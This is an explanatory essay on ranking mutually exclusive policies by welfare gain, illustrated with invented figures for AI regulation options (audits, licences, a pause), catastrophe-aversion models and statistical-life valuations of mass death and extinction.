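# Ranking policy options by welfare when harms may be catastrophic or irreversible

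## What it means to rank policies by welfare gain

Governments often have to choose among policies that they cannot combine, and one way to choose is to rank the policies by welfare gain. An analyst estimates how much better or worse off each policy would leave people, expresses the gains and losses in money, and recommends the policy with the largest net gain. The method is part of cost-benefit analysis, which economists first used to judge investments such as roads and waterworks. The British and American governments now also apply it to regulations.

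Rules for advanced AI are hard to rank by welfare gain. Suppose a government can choose only one of four policies for the companies that build the most capable systems: add no new rule, require outside audits, grant licences on condition that the probability of a catastrophe stays under a stated ceiling, or order a pause. Each would change how soon useful products arrive, what companies pay to comply and how likely a disaster is. Deciding which policy is best requires weighing these very different effects against one another.

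### Welfare, baseline and expected value

Welfare here means how well people's lives go, which cost-benefit analysts judge by people's own preferences. The OECD manual *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines a benefit as any increase in human well-being and a cost as any reduction. Analysts measure a benefit by the largest sum a person would give up to have it, called willingness to pay. If someone stands to lose something they have a right to, the proper measure is the smallest sum they would take in exchange, called willingness to accept. Measurements have shown that willingness to accept can be much higher than willingness to pay, although economists used to expect the two to be close. It may therefore matter a good deal whether the public has a right to be free of a risk from AI or has to pay developers to avoid it.

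A policy's welfare gain is measured against a baseline, which is what analysts expect to happen if the government adopts no new rule. The baseline may differ a lot from the present, since AI companies would go on building in the meantime. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public decisions, calls the baseline "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it on the shortlist even when it fails to meet the government's objectives. The option of no new rule has a welfare gain of zero, so a rule with a negative gain is worse than doing nothing.

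Nobody knows in advance how a rule will turn out, so analysts calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A rule that has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a loss of 50, and no other effect, has an expected benefit of 5. The calculation needs probabilities, and the OECD manual uses "risk" only when analysts have them and "uncertainty" when they do not.

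### The net social benefit criterion

A compact statement of the criterion comes from two economists who have spent years estimating the returns to early childhood programmes. García and Heckman (2022), in *Three Criteria for Evaluating Social Programs*, write the net social benefit of a project as

NSB = B − Ω(D)

B is the sum of the project's benefits, including those to the people it is meant for, spillovers to everyone else, and any value outsiders place on the beneficiaries' gains. D is the direct cost, by which García and Heckman mean the consumption people forgo to free resources for the project. Ω (omega) is the full cost to society of financing D. When effects stretch over years, analysts first use a discount rate to convert benefits and costs to present values.

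Ω is needed because governments usually pay with taxes, and taxes change what people do. Some people work less, and others hire accountants or move assets to avoid tax, so society loses more than the treasury collects. In the simplest version, given in a companion paper, García and Heckman's *On Criteria for Evaluating Social Programs* (2022), each unit of net public spending costs society 1 + φ, where φ is the welfare loss from raising one more unit of tax. *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, by Johansson and Kriström, recounts an early estimate by the economist William Vickrey, who in the 1950s put the cost of covering the New York subway's deficit from city taxes at 130 cents per dollar. At that rate, a programme that spends 100 must bring benefits of more than 130 to be worthwhile. García and Heckman add that the true Ω need not be proportional to spending, so a project at ten times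 the scale may cost society more than ten times as much to finance.

Economists have no widely accepted method for estimating how large the mark-up should be (Spackman 2021). Johansson and Kriström point to cases in which a euro of tax revenue costs society less than a euro. *Should CBAs include a correction for the marginal excess burden of taxation*, a discussion paper from the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, recommends no mark-up, arguing that the redistribution achieved through taxes is worth roughly what the distortion costs.

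This dispute probably matters less for AI rules than for preschools. Most of the cost of an audit requirement or a pause would fall on companies and their customers, through compliance work and delayed products. Those losses should be counted in full, but no tax has to finance them, and Johansson and Kriström ask why the mark-up should apply to a project outside the government's budget. It would apply only to spending on the regulator's own staff and equipment.

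García and Heckman also deliberately exclude from B the extra tax people pay when a project makes them richer. That tax is a transfer from the public to the government, so it adds nothing to the total. B already includes the higher income, and adding the tax would count part of that income twice.

### Differences and ratios

The benefit-cost ratio, B/Ω(D), is greater than one exactly when the net social benefit is positive, so the two tests always agree on whether a single proposal is better than the baseline. They can disagree when there are several proposals to rank. Suppose a small rule costs 1 and brings benefits of 5, while a large rule costs 100 and brings benefits of 200. The small rule has the higher ratio, 5 compared with 2, but it leaves people better off by only 4, while the large rule leaves them better off by 100. If the government can adopt only one of them, choosing by the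 ratio gives up 96 in net benefit, because the large rule costs 99 more than the small one and brings 195 more in benefits.

The ratio also depends on whether analysts count a harm as a cost or as a reduction in benefits. Suppose half of the large rule's cost of 100 is the harm done by delayed medicines. An analyst could equally well subtract that 50 from the benefits, and the ratio would rise from 200/100, or 2, to 150/50, or 3, even though the rule's effects were the same. Benefits minus costs would be 100 either way. American guidance on *Regulatory Impact Analysis* repeats the warning in Circular A-4, the White House manual for regulatory analysis, that the ratio "is not a meaningful indicator of net benefits". HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* still lists over-emphasis on ratios among the problems to fix in British practice.

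The marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is a newer and better-founded ratio. It divides what a policy's recipients would be willing to pay for it by its net cost to the government, after counting later savings and extra tax revenue. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated it for 133 policy changes in the United States. García and Heckman, in their companion paper, criticised the measure using an example of two programmes, called A and B below. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2022) replied in *The Case for Using the MVPF in Empirical Welfare Analysis*. They corrected the definition, since their denominator does not include the mark-up φ, reworked the figures with φ set at one third, and added programme C.

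| Programme | Benefit to recipients | Upfront public spending | Later public savings | Net social benefit | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 100 | 25 | 400 | 6.67 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | infinite |
| C | 100 | 100 | 99 | about 99 | 100 |

A ranks first by a wide margin on net social benefit but last on the MVPF. García and Heckman take this as proof that the MVPF is a poor guide, because it favours programmes that pay the government back over programmes that do people the most good. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser answer that C has a net cost to the government of 1, compared with 75 for A. The government could run C 75 times for the price of A, and the benefits would total more than 7,400.

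The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it works only if the government can repeat the programme, as it could by opening a job-training scheme in seventy-five towns. A country can't repeat a licensing system for AI developers in this way, and if it picks the cheap rule, it can't also adopt the alternative. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser themselves accept that ratios should be compared between policies of similar size.

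The case for ranking by ratio is much stronger when an agency has to divide a fixed budget among projects that do not exclude one another. Suppose an agency with a budget of 100 can spend it all on one large project that brings benefits of 250, or on ten small projects that cost 10 and bring 40 each. The large project has a net gain of 150, while the small ones have a net gain of only 30 each but 300 together. Ranking the projects by ratio correctly puts the small ones first, whereas ranking them by individual net gain favors the large one. The OECD manual accordingly advises agencies with limited capital to rank projects by benefit-cost ratio and fund them in that order until the money runs out. This advice is compatible with García and Heckman's rule for a fixed budget, which is to choose the affordable set of projects with the largest total net benefit. Ranking by ratio is a quick and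 reliable way to find that set as long as no project is so large that fitting it in or leaving it out would leave much of the budget unspent.

Bergstrom, Dodds and Rios (2024), in *Optimal Policy Reforms*, trace much of the dispute to who is deciding. Their example is a preschool programme that costs $1,000 now and returns $500 in later taxes. A national legislature can borrow against that $500 and spend it, so it should compare policies by the MVPF, weighted by how much each group's gains matter. An education department does not receive the $500, so it should compare them by weighted net social benefit. Their results cover small, budget-neutral adjustments to many existing policies at once, which is a different problem from choosing one rule out of four.

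The MVPF also gives odd rankings when the government bears almost none of the cost. For example, an AI rule that leaves people better off by 10 on balance and needs 0.1 of public money has an MVPF of 100, while one that leaves them better off by 30 and needs 1 has an MVPF of 30. Nearly all of that gap comes from how much public money the regulator needs. Mutually exclusive rules like these should be ranked by the difference between B and Ω(D), provided that both terms measure what they are supposed to measure in the formula.

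### What the criterion takes for granted

Economists once held that they could call a policy an improvement only if at least one person gained and no one lost. Hardly any real policy meets this condition, which is named after Vilfredo Pareto. In the 1930s Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, the compensation principle, under which a policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do so. For example, a pause on AI development would pass if it saved the public 60 and cost developers 40. Requiring a positive net social benefit applies this test numerically, and so assumes that gains to some people can offset losses to others.

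The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a policy can shift incomes and prices so that both adopting it and reversing it pass the test. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the policy with the largest measured net benefit may not be the best one. The OECD manual reports both results and notes that economists still disagree about how much they matter in practice.

An unweighted sum raises a moral problem because it counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser give the example of the 1993 US budget law, which raised the top rate of income tax and expanded a wage subsidy for low earners. By their estimates, it took $1.85 from the affluent for every $1.12 of benefit to the recipients of the subsidy. Its net social benefit was therefore negative in an unweighted sum, but a person who cares enough about poverty could reasonably support it. Analysts can include this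 view by using welfare weights, which count a gain for more when it goes to people who have less, but someone has to choose the weights.

The criterion also requires measuring every effect on one scale. Analysts use money for convenience, and it can measure more than critics sometimes suppose, including what people will pay to preserve a forest they never mean to visit. Rights and duties are harder to measure this way. The OECD manual takes up a proposal by the economist Alan Randall to treat welfare as one moral consideration among several, with the others limiting what a net welfare gain can justify. In Britain, officials following the Green Book are expected to describe in words or quantities the effects they cannot value in pounds, and to treat the ranking by net value as a first step toward a decision.

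Finally, the prices in the sum come from choices people have made, which nearly always concern small changes. The extra pay that workers demand for a slightly more dangerous job shows how much they value avoiding a small added risk. The price of a litre of water shows what one more litre is worth to somebody who already has plenty, so multiplying it by all the water in a country would give far too low a value for the whole supply. Bergstrom and colleagues confine their theory to small reforms for a similar reason. To rank large ones, a government would need to know how welfare varies across policies that nobody has tried.

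### Catastrophic, irreversible and contested harm

A catastrophic harm is a loss too large to treat as a small change in people's income or risk, with human extinction as the extreme case. Its size makes it harder to assume that observed choices can price the loss, because there are no market or survey data on people making trades at anything like that scale.

A harm is irreversible if undoing it would be impossible or would demand more than society could bear. The loss of a species is the standard example, and the public release of a dangerous AI model may be another, since its developer cannot recall the copies. Such harms make it harder to assume that gains can offset losses, because the people harmed can only receive a substitute for what they lost.

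A harm is contested when informed people disagree about how bad it is, or whether it is bad at all. For example, some people see the replacement of human company by AI companions as a serious loss, while others see it as a harmless preference. Such harms make it harder to assume that all effects can be measured on a single scale, because an analyst who assigns any one figure takes a side in the disagreement.

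An event can belong to more than one of these categories. Extinction belongs to all of them, since philosophers disagree about whether the loss includes the lives of people who would never be born.

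## A worked ranking of four ways to regulate advanced AI

This example uses numbers to show a full ranking of the four AI policies. The numbers are invented, not estimates. One year's national output is 100, and a catastrophe costs 1,000, or ten years' output. Each policy's cost includes compliance work, delayed products and the regulator's budget. Costs and probabilities cover the same period.

Each option has a rough counterpart in the American debate of 2026. Adding no new rule is close to the position of President Trump, who dismissed the AI companies' own calls for regulation in September (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Audits resemble the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would have independent verification organisations review developers of the largest models (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The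 licence borrows its risk ceiling from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan describes its example as capping each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at 1 percent a month (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). The pause follows a proposal to halt development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules (Boston 25 News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

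| Option | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss prevented | Welfare gain | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 2.0% | 0 | 0 | none |
| Audits | 0.5 | 1.6% | 4 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Licence with a risk ceiling | 4 | 1.0% | 10 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Pause | 12 | 0.6% | 14 | 2 | 1.17 |

If p is the chance of catastrophe that remains under a rule, then

welfare gain = (2.0% − p) × 1,000 − cost

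The licence, for example, lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. One percent of 1,000 is 10, and subtracting the cost of 4 leaves 6.

The licence ranks first because the government can adopt only one of the four options and the licence has the largest welfare gain. Audits have by far the highest ratio, but moving from audits to the licence costs another 3.5 and prevents another 6 in expected losses, so a government that stopped at audits would give up 2.5 in welfare. Moving from the licence to the pause costs another 8 and prevents only another 4.

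### Switch points

The figure of 1,000 for the loss from a catastrophe is uncertain, so it helps to check how wrong it could be before the choice would change. Two options tie when the extra cost of the stricter one equals the extra loss it is expected to prevent. The switch point, the size of loss at which they tie, is therefore the extra cost divided by the extra cut in the probability of catastrophe.

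| Comparison | Extra cost | Extra cut in probability | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule and audits | 0.5 | 0.4 points | 125 |
| Audits and licence | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 583 |
| Licence and pause | 8 | 0.4 points | 2,000 |

Adding no new rule is best if the loss from a catastrophe is below 125. Audits are best from 125 to 583, the licence from 583 to 2,000 (about six to twenty years' output), and the pause above 2,000. The places below the licence in that range are less stable. The pause ranks above adding no new rule once the loss exceeds 857 and above audits once it exceeds 1,150, so a modest increase in the loss can move it from last place to second.

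If the licence cost more than 7.4, it would not rank first at any size of loss, because audits would beat it for smaller losses and the pause would beat it for larger ones. Analysts can use the same method on other inputs, such as the discount rate. The University of Queensland's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a textbook chapter on cost-benefit analysis, compares two projects that each cost 15,000 at the start, one with early benefits and one with later but larger benefits. Their ranking reverses at a discount rate of 9 percent.

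The ranking uses the loss multiplied by each option's probability of catastrophe, so doubling all four probabilities has the same effect as doubling the loss. If the loss stays at 1,000 and each rule cuts risk in the same proportion as before, audits rank first once the chance of catastrophe under no new rule exceeds 0.25 percent. The licence ranks first above about 1.2 percent, and the pause above 4 percent.

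Published estimates of the danger vary much more widely than that. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent for a period of rapid development at full speed. These figures concern different events and periods, so they can't go directly into the table. But all of them are above 4 percent, while someone who thought the risk was 0.2 percent would rank the option of no new rule first. The licence's lead in the example depends heavily on the choice of 2 percent.

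An error about a single rule can change the ranking. If the licence left a risk above 1.25 percent instead of 1.0, audits would come first even with every other number unchanged. But overlooking a danger that none of the rules can reduce, perhaps from developers abroad, would not affect the gains, because that danger adds the same amount to every probability.

### Building the option list

The pause beats doing nothing by 2. A government that compared only those two options would order a pause and miss the licence, which beats the pause by 4. The government's choice therefore depends heavily on which options analysts list and how they describe them.

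Every gain has to be measured from the same baseline. Suppose one team measures audits against no new rule and gets a gain of 3.5. Another team assumes that audits are already law and measures the licence from there. The licence then prevents another 6 for an extra cost of 3.5, so its gain is 2.5. Both calculations are right, but comparing the results would wrongly rank audits above the licence.

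The baseline should also include rules that will exist anyway. Saxena reports that the federal bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If those state laws would cut the risk from 2.0 to 1.8 percent at no extra cost, and each federal rule would still leave the risk shown in the table, every federal rule's gain would fall by 2. The licence would still rank above the audits, with a gain of 4 compared with 1.5, but the pause would have a gain of zero.

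The probability and the loss must refer to the same event. A June draft of the federal legislation, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that certain uses or actions of a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An event just over that threshold would do far less harm than the loss of ten years' national output. An analyst who combined the probability of the smaller event with the cost of the larger one would greatly exaggerate the benefit of every rule.

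A ranking can also omit a good option that falls between two others. One candidate is compulsory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each frontier model but cannot block its release. Developers would have to do more than under an audit but less than under a licence. If such testing cost 1.5, it would rank above the licence as long as the remaining risk was below 1.25 percent.

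The benefit of testing would depend on CAISI's staffing, because developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose the tests would cut the risk by 0.8 points if CAISI always finished them, for a gain of 6.5. If it finished only half, and the benefit fell by half while the cost stayed the same, the gain would be 2.5. The option would then drop from first place to third out of five, behind the licence and audits. A "pause" can also refer to quite different options, since the freed computing power could go to customers or to safety research.

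The options must exclude one another, but many measures can be combined, so each combination counts as a separate package, and the government can choose only one. By November 2026, American proposals ranged from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some bills already combine measures. The Sanders bill would begin with a pause and then require federal approval before deployment, and WLRN reports that the FRONTIER Act would combine audits with a power to suspend development when catastrophe is imminent.

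Adding up the gains of separate measures would usually give the wrong value for a package, because each measure's gain depends on what else is adopted. Suppose a requirement to maintain a way of shutting models down costs 1 and cuts the risk by 0.3 points when adopted alone, for a gain of 2. Adopting it with audits might cut the risk by 0.6 points in total, less than the 0.7 points the two would cut separately, because auditors would have caught some of the same problems. The package would gain 4.5, which is 1 more than audits alone. Under a licence, the regulator would already demand most of the same precautions, so the requirement might cut the risk by only another 0.05 points. Adding it would then lower the gain from 6 to 5.5.

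Budgets can be handled in the same way. In an example from the University of Queensland, an agency has 500 to spend on capital. One project uses all of it and has a net benefit of 675. Two others together also use all of it and have a combined net benefit of 565. Comparing whole packages correctly favors the single project, even though one of the pair has the best ratio of net benefit to capital. But the number of packages doubles with each added measure, so three measures make eight packages, including the empty one, and ten make 1,024. Analysts can discard many of these as pointless or impossible, but they should do so before the ranking and give their reasons.

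### When there are several catastrophes to avert

So far the example has treated an AI catastrophe as the only one a country might face. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, asked which disasters a society should avert when it faces several, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism. They found that it may be best not to avert some of them, even when the benefit of averting each one, taken alone, exceeds the cost.

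They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by w, the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and forever, to avert it. The cost is τ (tau), the share they would actually have to give up. With only one catastrophe, the ordinary test works, and society should avert it if w is greater than τ.

Their simplest example has two disasters that are certain to strike later, each of which would halve consumption. Utility curvature, written η (eta), measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Here η is 2, so an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone who has half as much to consume. If only one disaster were coming, people would give up 33 percent of their consumption to avert it. If both were coming, they would give up 40 percent to avert either one alone, because they expect to be poorer and so value what they can save more highly.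 They would give up only 60 percent to avert both, less than the 80 percent that the two separate figures add up to, because paying to avert one disaster leaves them less to spend on the other.

Suppose that averting each disaster costs 35 percent of consumption. Either project passes the ordinary test on its own, because it is worth 40 percent. Martin and Pindyck calculate welfare as −5 if society averts neither disaster, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. The best choice is to avert only one, since −4.62 is the highest of the three. Once people have paid for one project, the other is worth only 33 percent of their remaining consumption, which is less than the 35 percent it costs.

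For larger sets of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck first convert each benefit and cost into changes in utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should then avert the set of catastrophes with the highest value of

V = (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Averting nothing gives V = 1. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "Benefits Add, Costs Multiply". The formula applies when η is above 1. Each further cost then reduces welfare more, because earlier costs have already made people poorer.

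In one of their cases, η is 2 and there are three threats, which for convenience can be a pandemic, a flood and an earthquake. People would give up half their consumption to avert the pandemic, and doing so costs a third, which makes B equal to 1 and K equal to 0.5. For the flood and the earthquake, people would each time give up three eighths and have to pay a fifth, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25. The formula gives these values:

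| Threats averted | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Flood or earthquake | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Pandemic | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 / 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Pandemic and one other | 2.6 / 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Flood and earthquake | 2.2 / 1.56 | 1.41 |

The best plan is to avert the flood and the earthquake but not the pandemic. A government that chose projects one at a time would miss it. It would start with the pandemic, the best choice if it could avert only one threat, then add the flood, raising V to 1.39, and stop there because adding the earthquake would lower V. It could reach the best plan only by undoing its first decision. The general method is to compare every possible set of projects, as with packages of AI rules.

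Martin and Pindyck also derive a hurdle for averting a second catastrophe. If society is certain to avert one with benefit B₁, it should avert another only if the second's benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, is greater than 1 + B₁. In their example, people would give up 60 percent of consumption to avert the more serious threat and 20 percent to avert the lesser one, which costs 10 percent to avert. With η at 3, the lesser threat has a ratio of about 2.4 and the hurdle is 6.25. Society should therefore not avert the lesser threat, even though, considered alone, people would give up twice what averting it costs.

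How much the projects interfere with one another depends on η. When η is 1, they can be judged separately. When it is very high, society should avert only one catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck tried the rule on rough figures for seven threats, none of them AI. With η at 2, it was best to avert all but earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With η at 4, it was best to avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. At both values, the benefit of averting each threat on its own exceeded the cost, even for the threats left out.

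The result also depends on costs taking a fixed share of consumption. If averting a catastrophe slowed the growth of consumption instead, and benefits took the same form, projects could be judged one at a time. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge this but think it is more realistic to treat the cost as a loss of consumption. They also accept that the ordinary test is adequate for projects that are few in number and small relative to the economy. A licence with a one-time cost of 4 percent of a year's output is small by that standard, but a long list of safety rules might not be. If society faces many identical threats, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, Martin and Pindyck find that it should avert 17 of them if η is 2 and only 6 if η is 4.

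Most AI rules would reduce a risk without removing it, and the model allows for this. Halving the chance of a catastrophe has half the B of eliminating it, but people would give up more than half as much consumption for it. If they would give up 50 percent of consumption to eliminate a threat and η is 2, they would give up 33 percent to halve it. A partial measure such as a licence may therefore be worth more than the fraction of the risk it removes would suggest.

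Spending on other dangers can still affect the choice among AI rules. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) adds deaths to the model and finds that people would give up 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. If a government had already decided to buy protection worth 10 percent, the hurdle for an AI rule would be about 1.11 with η at 2 and 1.37 with η at 4. The licence's ratio of 2.5 exceeds both figures, while the pause's ratio of 1.17 exceeds only the first. This comparison is rough, because a higher η would also increase the value of preventing a large loss.

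An AI rule and a pandemic programme may also prevent some of the same disasters, since a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Martin and Pindyck handle such overlaps by grouping the threats that a single policy would reduce. Valuing the two programmes separately and adding the results would count some averted pandemics twice.

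## Putting a value on mass death and human extinction

In the four-option example, a catastrophe cost ten years' output, a figure chosen for convenience. If the catastrophe would kill people, most of its cost is the deaths. Governments' standard way to include deaths in a cost-benefit analysis is to use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Some economists have used the VSL to estimate the cost of everyone dying.

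### Pricing a small risk

Suppose a rule would lower each of 100,000 people's risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. On average it would prevent one death among them, though nobody could say whose. If each person would pay $100 for the reduction, the group would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life (VSL). *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains the measure with a group of this size. The economist Alan Krupnick, quoted in Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, describes the VSL as "the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit". It does not measure what someone would pay to escape certain death.

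Analysts can find the $100 by asking people, or by watching what they buy and which jobs they take. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags as examples of such purchases. American agencies rely mainly on wages. If workers in a dangerous trade earn an extra $100 for each added 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the VSL is again $10 million. Using wages to judge a safety rule also assumes, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) explains, that a rational worker should want about as much money to accept a small risk as he would pay to remove one.

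Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are rough. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a VSL of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. A survey described in Resources for the Future's *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity* produced values from 1.2 to 3.8 million Canadian dollars, depending on the size of the risk reduction. If people valued each unit of risk reduction equally, the size would not affect the result. Some critics reject the evidence from wages. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, criticizes a newspaper article for repeating the claim that workers demand extra pay for deadly jobs. If many people take such jobs because they have little choice, their wages will understate what safety is worth to them.

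### From one life to a whole population

Most environmental policies make marginal changes in relatively small risks, as EPA (2024) notes in its guidelines, and analysts add up those changes over everyone affected. The crudest way to price extinction is to apply the same method to everyone on Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, multiplies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $5 million by the world's population. For six billion people, the total is $30 quadrillion.

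Shulman and Thornley use the VSL more modestly, to judge a package of measures that the US government could fund against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the chance of one at about 1.85 percent over a decade, based on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. That gives the average American about a 1 percent risk of dying in one, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

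| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a catastrophe | 0.1 points |
| Share of Americans a catastrophe would kill | at least 5/9 |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7 percent | $646 billion |

The benefit of $646 billion is well above the cost, even though Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They use the lowest VSL in the official range and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start, while the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. With a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit would be about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the result does not require much concern for people not yet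 born.

The least supported input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement that no record of past catastrophes could confirm.

Comparing the total benefit with the total cost can also hide projects that cost more than they are worth. Suppose half of the $400 billion would cut the chance by 0.08 percentage points and the other half by only 0.02. The first $200 billion would bring benefits worth $517 billion and the second only $129 billion, so the government should fund only the first, even though the whole package is worth more than it costs. On the cautious figures, the package's benefits are only 1.6 times its cost, so some of its parts probably aren't worth funding.

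This objection applies less to AI than to pandemics. Pandemic measures account for nearly $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, while AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. At their valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A smaller country would find it hard to justify the full package alone, since a country with a fifth of America's population would receive a fifth of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of measures too expensive for any one of them.

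### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) begins with a short calculation for the United States. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so people should be willing to pay 1 percent of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year's output per person, which is about $86,000 according to a profile of Jones by Gilson (2026). For comparison, Jones notes that the country gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. He does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

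The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk completely. How much to spend also depends on how far spending would reduce it, and for this Jones builds a model. A typical person divides an income y between consumption and an amount x for reducing the risk of extinction. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, extinction either happens or it does not. The person chooses x to maximise

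u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the utility of consumption, δ(x) is the risk that remains after spending x, V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it to the present. Future generations get no weight in the main results. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for the average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which he treats as low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

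In the full model, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. A sum equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. At these baseline values, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Input changed from the baseline | Optimal spending, percent of GDP a year |
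|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only 20 percent of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| 80 percent of the risk is removable | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable part | 12.5 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2 |
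| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 |

Spending falls when money is less effective than in the baseline, because spending is less worthwhile. It also falls when money is more effective, because people can remove most of the danger with less money.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third, where the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk from 2 percent to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

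These spending shares look too high on Jones's own figures. He estimates that people would pay at most about 60 percent of one year's output to remove all of the removable risk. Spread over ten years, that is 6 percent a year, yet in the baseline they pay 15.8 percent a year to remove two-thirds of it. This is probably because the model counts ten years of reduced consumption as if it were one year's. If all ten years count, the first dollar of spending in the baseline yields only about 42 cents of benefit, and the optimum is to spend nothing. At the top of Jones's range for effectiveness, where spending a year's GDP would remove 99 percent of the removable risk, the optimum rises to about 2 percent of GDP a year.

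The $100,000 figure does not depend on this accounting and is more useful for ranking policies. At that value, a rule that cuts risk cheaply can pass easily, but one that needs a year's output to remove a quarter of a 1 percent risk cannot. The four-option example assumes that risk is much cheaper to reduce than Jones does, since its licence halves a 2 percent risk for only 4 percent of a year's output.

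In slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies build AI. Jones takes development as given in that paper and examines the trade-off between risk and faster growth in an earlier model.

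### Why extinction differs from a deep recession

A figure such as ten years' output makes extinction look like a very long recession. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, used his 2026 Giblin Lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, to explain why it has a different structure. He writes welfare as

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

The formula adds up the utility of consumption, u(c_t), over all future time. The term e^(−ρt) reduces the weight of later years at the discount rate ρ (rho), and E takes the average over possible outcomes. The survival term S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers c_t temporarily, while extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently.

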